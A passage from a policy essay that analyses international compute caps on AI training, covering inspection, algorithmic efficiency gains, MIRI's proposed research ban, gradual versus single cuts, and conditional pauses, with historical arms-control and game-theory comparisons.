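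It therefore makes more sense to tie cuts to access than to a level of confidence. A government can decide to admit inspectors, provide records and allow tests, but it cannot guarantee that these measures will detect 90 per cent of violations. If it does everything the agreement requires and the tests still fail, postponing the cut only lets legal models get stronger. If it refuses access, its rival can reasonably wait. Coe and Vaynman's objection still applies, since a state may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out, but it would have to weigh those reasons before signing.

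The two governments could also start work on inspections before they agree on any cap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete inspection system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want an agreement. They could begin modestly with an AI version of the 1988 experiment. Each side could try to hide training runs on a few racks that contained nothing secret while the other looked for them. Both would learn how good their inspectors were without having to reveal a military site or a valuable model.

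Better inspection would probably make the first cut or two easier to verify, but by the third, inspectors would be looking for ten chips in a country with millions. If efficiency kept tripling every year, governments would have to accept a growing chance of secret training runs or find a way to slow the research behind those gains.

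## Would a compute cap push rivals to compete secretly on algorithms?

A cap on training runs limits how much compute a developer may use, but not how efficiently the developer uses it. A model's capability depends roughly on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that may no longer triple its compute can get the same result by tripling its efficiency. A government that wants to stay ahead would therefore move money and people from data centres to algorithm research. It would also have reason to keep this research secret, because a rival that learned of a better training method could copy it or demand a lower cap. Such a method may fit into a few pages of code, which makes it easier to hide than a data centre that draws megawatts of power.

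### Cruisers and multiple warheads

Rivals have shifted their effort like this before. The 1922 naval treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but limited cruisers only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Few cruisers were then that big. Over the next decade the main navies built dozens of heavy cruisers, many of them close to the maximum, and Japan had completed eight by the end of 1929. The treaty was partly responsible, because it freed money and shipyards and because navies came to treat the maximum as the standard. But Britain already had a few cruisers nearly that big, and navies with long sea routes to patrol would have built more anyway.

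The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had deployed its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Each side's stock of long-range warheads at least doubled during the decade. The freeze cannot have started a programme that was already years old, but with launcher numbers fixed, putting more warheads on each missile was an obvious way to keep expanding.

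AI is closer to the second case. Even without a cap, developers spend most of their research compute on experiments. A cap would let this competition over algorithms continue and give developers a new reason to hide it. The powers eventually limited cruisers and multiple warheads, but only because they could count them. The second missile treaty, for example, treated every missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. Developers can improve algorithms without flight tests that a rival could watch.

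### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

The closest thing to a trial of a compute limit is the US export controls that have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls. Its engineers reorganised the training to make up for the slower connections, and the model came close to the best American ones. This is good evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, but not that it encourages secrecy, since DeepSeek published its methods. A falling cap could give developers more reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing a better one could lead to the next cut.

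In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, drew attention with Kimi K3, a model that approached the leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited computing resources (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). How limited those resources were is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations (Stan 2026, *White House*).

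More evidence appeared in November. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, that record a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, with the computing power of roughly 600 H100s. They could perform more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP in three months at half speed, about twice MIRI's proposed cap. Stan also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China.

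If the documents are right, Moonshot rented chips at about four and a half times the American rate, Bloomberg estimates. It would hardly have paid that much if clever engineering could easily have replaced them. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) says the company was also looking for Nvidia chips to use remotely in Europe. After the United States restricted such remote access in November, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

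So Chinese developers have used better algorithms to get more from their chips, but they have also worked hard to get more chips. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of Kimi K3's performance came from Moonshot's own methods and how much from smuggled chips, rented chips or distillation. Moonshot's position also differs from that of a developer under a treaty, because it needs more compute every year to keep up with its American rivals, whereas a cap would limit those rivals too. A treaty would also need a rule on distillation, because developers could otherwise train small, legal models on the outputs of large models built before the treaty.

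### How much compute does the research need?

If finding better algorithms required huge experiments, a compute cap would slow that research too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations that developers had used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett used the original research paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The work behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one eight-chip machine. Sixteen H100s at half speed could repeat it in under an hour and a half.

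A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, usually because they did the same calculation more efficiently and researchers only had to check that it ran faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100s.

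These figures may understate or overstate the compute needed. They leave out failed experiments and the later work that showed an innovation still helped in larger models, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute needed, measured in FLOP, is also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, half of the new innovations that need significant compute would take more than 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap like MIRI's would still allow many of them, because it limits each training run, while Barnett adds up all of a paper's experiments. Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and expects the same of export controls.

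*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think a cap would help. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, then several together. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, together made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that size.

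They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. About 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, the two changes that help large models most. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

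If most gains appear only in large runs, a cap would prevent developers from using some new methods and from discovering that they work. But Gundlach and colleagues find the 3,360-fold gain at a scale far below MIRI's starting cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would need four threefold cuts to come down to that level. The starting cap would therefore take away none of the gains they describe, though it might hide future methods that need larger runs.

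The finding also rests on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. The 22,000-fold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted statistical models to published results and found little sign that better algorithms had changed how performance improves with scale. The direct experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are stronger evidence, but they did not test improvements in data or anything newer than 2023.

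*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme example to explain what dependence on scale might mean. In it, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 100 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. If capability worked this way, a fixed cap on compute would keep limiting it without further cuts.

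But researchers may have developed methods for large runs simply because their compute kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that under a lasting limit they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects the same. Such methods would cause the most trouble for a falling cap, because they would make small, unmonitored clusters more dangerous.

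### Can researchers replace compute?

A state short of compute could also hire more researchers, who might choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how each lab changed its ratio of research compute to staff as the price of compute fell relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 would mean that when compute became 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, labs used about 2 per cent more of it per person. The two replace each other fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, while a value near 0 means labs need both in fixed proportions.

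Whitfill and Wu's first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for missing compute. The second assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, statistically no different from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The evidence is thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

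The disagreement matters less under a falling cap on training runs. In the second model, research slows because the largest models keep growing and each full-size experiment needs more compute. A falling cap would reduce the compute each one needs. In three months, a state with 260,000 H100-equivalents could carry out 1,000 training runs at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, or 27,000 after three threefold cuts to the cap. It would have plenty of compute for full-size experiments, whichever model is right. Only a limit on total chips, or on the research itself, would make those experiments scarce.

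### AI systems as researchers

A cap on training also leaves states free to run existing models, which can increasingly do research. Cunningham and colleagues consider when this would lead to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more staff or training compute. Their analysis is relevant to a training cap because the cap would stop training compute from growing.

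Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its models made them four times as productive, after the company's best score had risen by 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to grow, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

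Other evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's models from the year before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But in a test that month, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements quickly, then made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents might also run short of compute for experiments, a possibility that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out of its model. However, a low cap would leave enough compute for thousands of full-size runs, so they might never run short.

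Using AI models as researchers also helps a state hide its work on algorithms, because the state needs fewer people who might talk about it. From outside, a data centre where models are searching for better algorithms looks much the same as one that runs models for customers.

### How suspicion could drive the cap down

Suppose two states start with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and one secretly finds a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. It can now legally train a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The other state suspects this but cannot prove it, so it demands a threefold cut in the cap. If the first state accepts, it is back where it began, but its rival has only a third of the compute it had and no efficiency gain to make up for the loss. The rival then has a strong reason to seek a secret gain of its own, and the first state has a reason to suspect one and demand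 another cut.

The table shows what would happen if both states found a secret threefold gain before each cut. The last column assumes that a state breaks out with 260,000 H100-equivalents for three months.

| Rounds | Cap (FLOP) | Best legal model, in FLOP at the starting methods | Breakout model, in FLOP at the starting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^27 |
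| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

After three rounds, the cap has fallen 27-fold without making legal models weaker, while a breakout would produce a model equivalent to one that needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Each further algorithmic gain also becomes more useful to a cheat. At the lowest cap in the table, sixteen unmonitored H100s running at full speed would take 27 days to match the best legal model, or nine days with one more secret threefold gain.

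Nobody has observed this loop, because no compute cap exists, and several things could interrupt it. Spies and staff who change jobs would reveal some methods. A state that feared superintelligence might stop looking for gains, and one that suspected its rival might leave the agreement instead of asking for a deeper cut. But the Moonshot dispute shows how the suspicion might arise. When Moonshot produced an unexpectedly strong model with few chips, American officials accused it of using banned chips and copying American models, and the United States later tightened its controls. Under a treaty, a real improvement in algorithms could also look like a secret training run, and the state that made it could clear itself only by revealing the method.

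### MIRI's ban on research

MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training models across scattered data centres and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

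Each state would have its own agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. The United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would be entitled to asylum. If inspectors found a method that was not on the approved list in a medium-sized training run, they would treat it as evidence of prohibited research.

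Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A ban could also slow progress considerably even if it missed some secret projects, because laboratories depend on one another's discoveries. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek. If every innovation mattered equally and a secret team could make only five-seventeenths of the usual progress, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.4-fold. After three years, an unchanged cap would be 2.6 times too loose instead of 27 times. This rough estimate suggests that stopping publication might achieve more than hunting for secret laboratories.

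Small teams would still be hard to find. If each member of a secret project had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 200 people would have a 98 per cent chance of being exposed within the year, one with 20 people a 33 per cent chance, and one with five about a 10 per cent chance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative kind of AI. Challenge inspections, which force a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory.

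Researchers could also move abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few experts could disproportionately strengthen a project in a country outside the agreement, and that progress there would allow dangerous training on a smaller cluster. It proposes that the ban on assisting such projects still apply to people who move abroad, so that they would risk arrest, and that former AI developers be paid to do safer work. It expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage in compute.

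The ban would also restrict much legitimate science. General and specialised research are hard to separate, since a method that trains a medical model more cheaply may do the same for a chatbot. The ban might also restrict work that the pause is supposed to make time for. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made them much more useful and helped to start the commercial race.

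Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the US constitution may not allow such secrecy. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is also spread over many more companies and universities than bomb design was, and much of what the draft would restrict is already in textbooks.

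Governments could misuse the lists of researchers and the interviews to control scientists they disliked. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. That argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but others would be giving up a real freedom to avoid a danger they doubt. The treaty's protections for whistleblowers would probably also work unevenly, because a Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would take a much greater risk than an American one.

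AI systems that do research might be the hardest problem for the ban. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously pose much danger of advancing superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Evidence from 2026 makes that judgement look out of date. Unlike a human researcher, an AI system cannot seek asylum, and its operator can delete the record of what it discovered. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need to know what the largest data centres were asking their models to do, which would expose companies' secrets and their customers' private conversations.

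## Is a series of cuts easier to agree than one low cap?

Suppose the United States and China both think that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be safe. They could adopt it at once, as MIRI proposes, or start at Aguirre's 10^27 and divide the cap by ten every year. The gradual route requires both states to give up much less at the start, but it involves more decisions and lets developers train much stronger models before the cap reaches 10^24.

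### Small first steps

A series of cuts suits a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is. It gives up little in the first year and can stop cutting if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. Companies have time to wear out the chips they already own, and inspectors can practise on large training runs before they have to look for small ones.

Small steps may also build trust. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first might give the million and then see the other break the promise. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a little money.

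This works less well for compute, because a state that breaks out over any one cut can use all its chips. Under the earlier assumptions about T, the payoff from a breakout, a state with 260,000 H100-equivalents gains nothing by breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because it could not exceed that in three months. T is then 3, the same as the payoff from a year of mutual restraint. It rises to 7 at a cap of 10^26, 11 at 10^25 and 15 at 10^24. The early steps are therefore less risky, but once the cap reaches 10^24, each state is as exposed to a breakout as if the cap had started there.

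In papers from 1999 and 2002, another economist, Joel Watson, studied partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and so begin with little at stake, then raise the stakes over time. A dishonest partner may then give itself away early, while the other has little to lose. But the stakes have to rise slowly, or the dishonest partner will wait to cheat until it can gain more.

A falling cap might easily fail this test. Suppose a state sees no benefit in mutual restraint, so it values a year under the cap at 1, the same as a year of racing. Suppose it also values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year.

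| When it breaks out | Value to the state when the cap is 10^26 |
|---|---|
| At once | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| After the cut to 10^25 | 1 + 0.9 × (11 + 9) = 19 |
| After the cut to 10^24 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (15 + 9) = 21.3 |

The 9 in each row is the value of racing in all the years after the breakout. This state does best by obeying until the cap falls to 10^24, so its rival learns nothing from its good behaviour before then. It would prefer to break out at 10^26 only if the next cut were smaller than about 1.5-fold. At the illustrative rate of progress, a cut that small would not even offset the gains from better training methods.

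Early cuts could instead change domestic politics. Pahle and colleagues argued in 2018, using Germany and California as examples, that climate policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones later. Support for renewable energy, for instance, lowers its cost and creates companies that want more of it. Early compute cuts might similarly build an inspection industry and a market for specialised models. But they would leave the big AI companies in business with most of their chips, and those companies would have more to lose from the later cuts than from the first.

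### An experiment with rising stakes

The best direct evidence for gradual steps comes from a laboratory experiment. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people in Beijing into groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and could give either a fixed amount to the group or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double what they had given. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost the points they gave.

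In most sessions the highest stake was 14 points. A player who gave 14 ended the round with 34 if everyone else gave too, and with 6 if anyone did not. A player who gave nothing kept 20. Giving was therefore worthwhile, on average, if the player thought all three others were at least 50 per cent likely to give.

All the groups played for the high stake from the seventh round to the twelfth, but they had different experiences before that.

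| First six rounds | Groups | Groups in which all four gave in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High stake throughout | 18 | 16.7% |
| Stake of 2, then a jump to the high stake | 18 | 33.3% |
| Stake rising by 2 each round | 18 | 61.1% |

The gradual groups did best, and starting low was much less effective without gradual increases. In both sets of groups that started at 2 points, about 70 per cent succeeded in the early rounds. In the groups whose stake then jumped from 2 to 14, the success rate halved. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, partly because players could not see how many of the others had given.

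Ye and colleagues also found that more than 90 per cent of players gave in the first round when the stake was low, compared with about 60 per cent when it was high. If each player in a group of four has a 60 per cent chance of giving, all four will give only 13 per cent of the time. With two players, both would give 36 per cent of the time, so the United States and China might need a gradual start less than a larger group would.

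The experiment resembles a compute cap only if both states would rather keep to the cap than break it, because nobody in these groups could gain by holding back while the others gave. Leaders who fear superintelligence and mainly need assurance about their rival are in this position. If breaking the cap is tempting, a prisoner's dilemma is a better comparison, and the evidence there is weaker. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Starting with the smaller stake worked best, but cooperation was still low when the stake was high.

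The researchers also chose every stake and did not announce the later ones. Governments would have to agree on each cut, and a published schedule would tell them when the hard ones were coming. Gradual change does not always work best. When Offerman and van der Veen tested subsidies for contributing to a group project, raising the subsidy quickly to a high level increased contributions more than raising it slowly.

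### Cuts that states cannot undo

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, give a different reason to go slowly. In their model, two players each choose a level of cooperation and can raise it later but never lower it. Disarmament is one of their examples, because a state may struggle to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed. If one side stops disarming, the other cannot rearm in response and can only refuse to make more cuts. Neither will disarm fully at once, because it would then have no further cuts to withhold if the other stopped.

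In one of their examples, a state that cooperates at level *c* pays a cost of *c*²/2 and gains an amount equal to the other side's level. Both would do best if each chose a level of 1. If they give next year a weight of 0.8, the most they can achieve is a path on which each year's level depends on the last:

next level = 0.4 + (current level)² / 1.6

The two states start at 0.4, then go to 0.5 and 0.56, and reach about 0.69 in the tenth year. They keep getting closer to 0.8 but never reach it. The steps can't end, because each side would skip the last one once the other had no further step to withhold in response.

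This result fits a treaty under which states scrap their chips, but it fits a cap on training much less well, because a state that keeps its chips can resume training if its rival cheats. Lockwood and Thomas show that players who are patient enough can cooperate fully from the start if they can reverse their cooperation even slightly. MIRI's draft leaves most chips in use, so on this theory states need not approach its low cap slowly. However, the threat to resume training has to work in time, and it will not if a breakout gives one side a decisive lead within months.

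Trade agreements offer a third explanation for gradual cooperation. In Chisik (1998), countries that lower tariffs on each other's goods specialise and build capacity to serve each other's markets. They would lose that investment if they returned to high tariffs, so each step makes the next one safer. Refitting data centres with slow cables would have a similar effect. Without a change like this, each cut makes the next one riskier, because a breakout becomes more tempting.

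### Does early compliance mean much?

If both states obeyed the first two cuts, it might be because those cuts demanded little, though supporters of a series would present it as a sign that the treaty worked. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that most treaties ask states for only small changes from what they would have done anyway. The paper was replying to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment matters little. It compares this compliance to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has chosen easier music.

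They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. In their example, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats expects two periods of retaliation. A deeper treaty needs longer retaliation, and even if retaliation never ends, the largest reduction the two countries can sustain is about 37 per cent.

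A cap of 10^27 FLOP is easy to obey because it forbids almost nothing. The first real test would come when the falling cap forbade a model that a government badly wanted, perhaps in the third or fourth year. But the same argument also counts against a single low cap, which would demand nearly all the restraint on the first day. Downs and colleagues saw little evidence that states could achieve deep cooperation without better enforcement. A series of cuts at least gives governments a few years to build that enforcement, if they use the time for it.

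### The case for one low cap

A series of cuts may need many agreements instead of the one large agreement needed for a single low cap. If each of six cuts has a 90 per cent chance of going through, the chance that all six will is only 53 per cent. The parties could avoid this by signing the whole schedule at the start, but each government would then judge the deal by its final limit, and a small first step would lose much of its appeal.

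A low cap may also be a clearer line. Schelling observed that people who have to coordinate tend to settle on an option that stands out, which economists now call a focal point. "No gas" is an easier limit for two armies to keep to than "some gas", because nobody has to work out how much gas is too much. A ban on all new large models would stand out in the same way. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stand out only a little, since nothing special happens at that number. A cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would not stand out at all, and each government could easily propose a slightly different figure.

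The parties could keep the limits to round numbers by cutting the cap tenfold about every two years, which would roughly offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. Just before each cut, though, the cap would be almost ten times too high. A single low cap would also have to fall if methods kept improving, so it would remain a clear, fixed limit only if something like MIRI's proposed research ban worked.

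Timing might matter more than clarity. Leaders may be willing to take drastic steps only briefly, perhaps after a serious accident. If they used that moment to agree only on a first cap of 10^27, they would leave the harder cuts to successors who were less frightened. Hughes avoided this at the Washington naval conference by making his main offer on the first day. A limit adopted in a hurry could also lose support once the fear passes, but by then inspections would be running, and any state that wanted to resume larger training runs would have to do so openly.

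The most serious objection to a series of cuts is what developers could train while the limit is still falling. The table shows the tenfold yearly cuts described at the start of this section, assuming the illustrative threefold gain in efficiency.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Largest legal run, in FLOP at the starting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
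| 2 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 10^21 | 7.3 × 10^23 |

The cap reaches 10^24 after three years, but the parties need almost six to get down to the capability that an immediate cap of 10^24 would have allowed at the start. If they cut only threefold a year, they would never reach that level, because the cuts would only offset better methods.

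Later cuts also don't remove the models that developers trained under looser caps. Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. If running a model can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce such a model, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high.

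If governments start with too low a cap, they can raise it, though they lose some years of useful technology. Starting too high may be harder to undo, because even after lowering the cap they may not be able to find and delete every copy of a model trained under the old one.

### Which states have to join first?

Governments can also start with few members instead of loose limits. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observe that many international organisations begin with few members and expand. Starting with the states keenest to cooperate can produce deeper commitments, because reluctant states cannot weaken the first rules. Suppose three states each have a veto. Two would accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the third would accept nothing below 10^26. Together they could not agree on a cap below 10^26. The two willing states could adopt 10^24 alone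 and admit the third once it accepted their limit.

For compute, this works only if the willing states include those that lead in AI. A strict cap among countries that have no large models would slow nobody down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the cap elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

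Those estimates date from 2025, but they suggest a workable order. The two leading powers could agree on a low cap first, then use the next year or two to bring in everyone else, with chip supplies as an incentive. Only two governments would have to take part in the difficult negotiation. This does not help if one of the two is reluctant, which is the usual worry about both.

### MIRI's stages

MIRI wants a low cap but doubts that governments would accept one now. Scher and colleagues therefore describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

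1. The two leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries start tracking chips.
2. Senior officials get secure channels of communication. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are. They also give notice of large training runs.
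3. They negotiate the cap and the research limits, and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on making superintelligence safe.
6. Developers build it under continuing controls.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. They have not announced anything like the yearly disclosures or the notice of training runs.

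These stages should make the cap easier to accept, because each government would know more about the other's chips before it gave anything up. But the first three stages do not limit training, so each government gives up almost nothing until the fourth, when the sacrifice rises suddenly, much as it did for the groups in Beijing whose stake jumped from 2 points to 14. Testing inspections in the third stage might make the jump easier to accept, because the tests would give each side better reasons to trust the other than a few low-stakes promises would.

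The stages also have no timetable. Each year spent on the first three would let developers train stronger models and make the planned cap looser. A government that liked the talks but not the cap could stay in the second stage for a decade.

### A pause that depends on risk

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional treaty". Developers who wanted to train above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and the way they run their companies. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

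Governments might find a conditional pause easier to sign than a low cap, because they would have to pause only if the evidence called for it. Neither side would know in advance whose model would trigger the first pause. But once a pause was due, the state with the stronger model would have the most to lose and a good reason to dispute the evidence.

States could usually find grounds to dispute a test's results. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the results considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might do harm. The UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says a model that fails to show a dangerous ability in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that shows the ability may still not be dangerous in practice. For example,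 a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

Much would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, training continues whenever they are unsure, so with today's tests there might almost never be a pause. Miotti argues that developers should instead have to show that a model is safe. Training would then stop whenever they could not, which with today's tests might amount to a ban. A treaty that left the burden of proof vague would be easy to sign but would probably fail at the first disagreement.

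Under a conditional treaty, auditors would also need to test models during training and have the power to stop a run before it finishes. If they examined only finished models, a dangerous one would already exist by the time they found it.

### A low cap that may rise

The parties could instead start with a low cap and agree on what would allow them to raise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, and broad expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This proposal is vaguer than Finke's, which would have a new organisation write the conditions within five years.

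Under a series of cuts, a state that wants stronger AI can block the next cut and wait while better training methods loosen the current cap in practice. Under one low cap, that state needs its rival's consent to raise the limit, so a deadlock no longer favours it as much. Better methods would still loosen the low cap, but from a much lower starting point.

That makes the low cap safer but harder to agree on. A government that thinks the danger might be over in five years would worry that its rival would then refuse to raise the cap, to stop that government from getting ahead. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Governments that are less sure it needs to last that long might accept the cap only if it rose automatically once an independent panel confirmed that researchers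 had met the conditions for raising it. Both governments would have to trust that panel more than they trust each other.

### The designs side by side

| Design | First cost | Later decisions | Risk of stalling | Inspection needed | If talks stop halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of cuts from 10^27 | Low | Six or more cuts, unless agreed at the start | High, and delay loosens the cap | Light at first, then very heavy | Strong models exist and the cap is too high |
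| Single low cap | Very high | Few, if a research ban works | High before signing, lower afterwards | Heavy from the first day | No limit, if nobody has signed |
| MIRI's stages | Very low until the fourth stage | A new agreement at most stages | High before the fourth stage | Tests first, then heavy | Better information but no limit |
| Conditional pause | Moderate | One for each large model | High whenever a pause is due | Access to models and companies | Training continues, unless developers must prove safety |
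| Low cap that may rise | Very high | One for each increase | High, but delay keeps the cap low | Heavy from the first day | The low cap stays |

The designs that require governments to give up the least at the start do worst if talks stop halfway, because they leave most of the restrictions to later agreements. Adding a conditional pause to a series of cuts would help somewhat, because auditors could stop an alarming model even if governments had not agreed on the next cut.

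### How much time is there?

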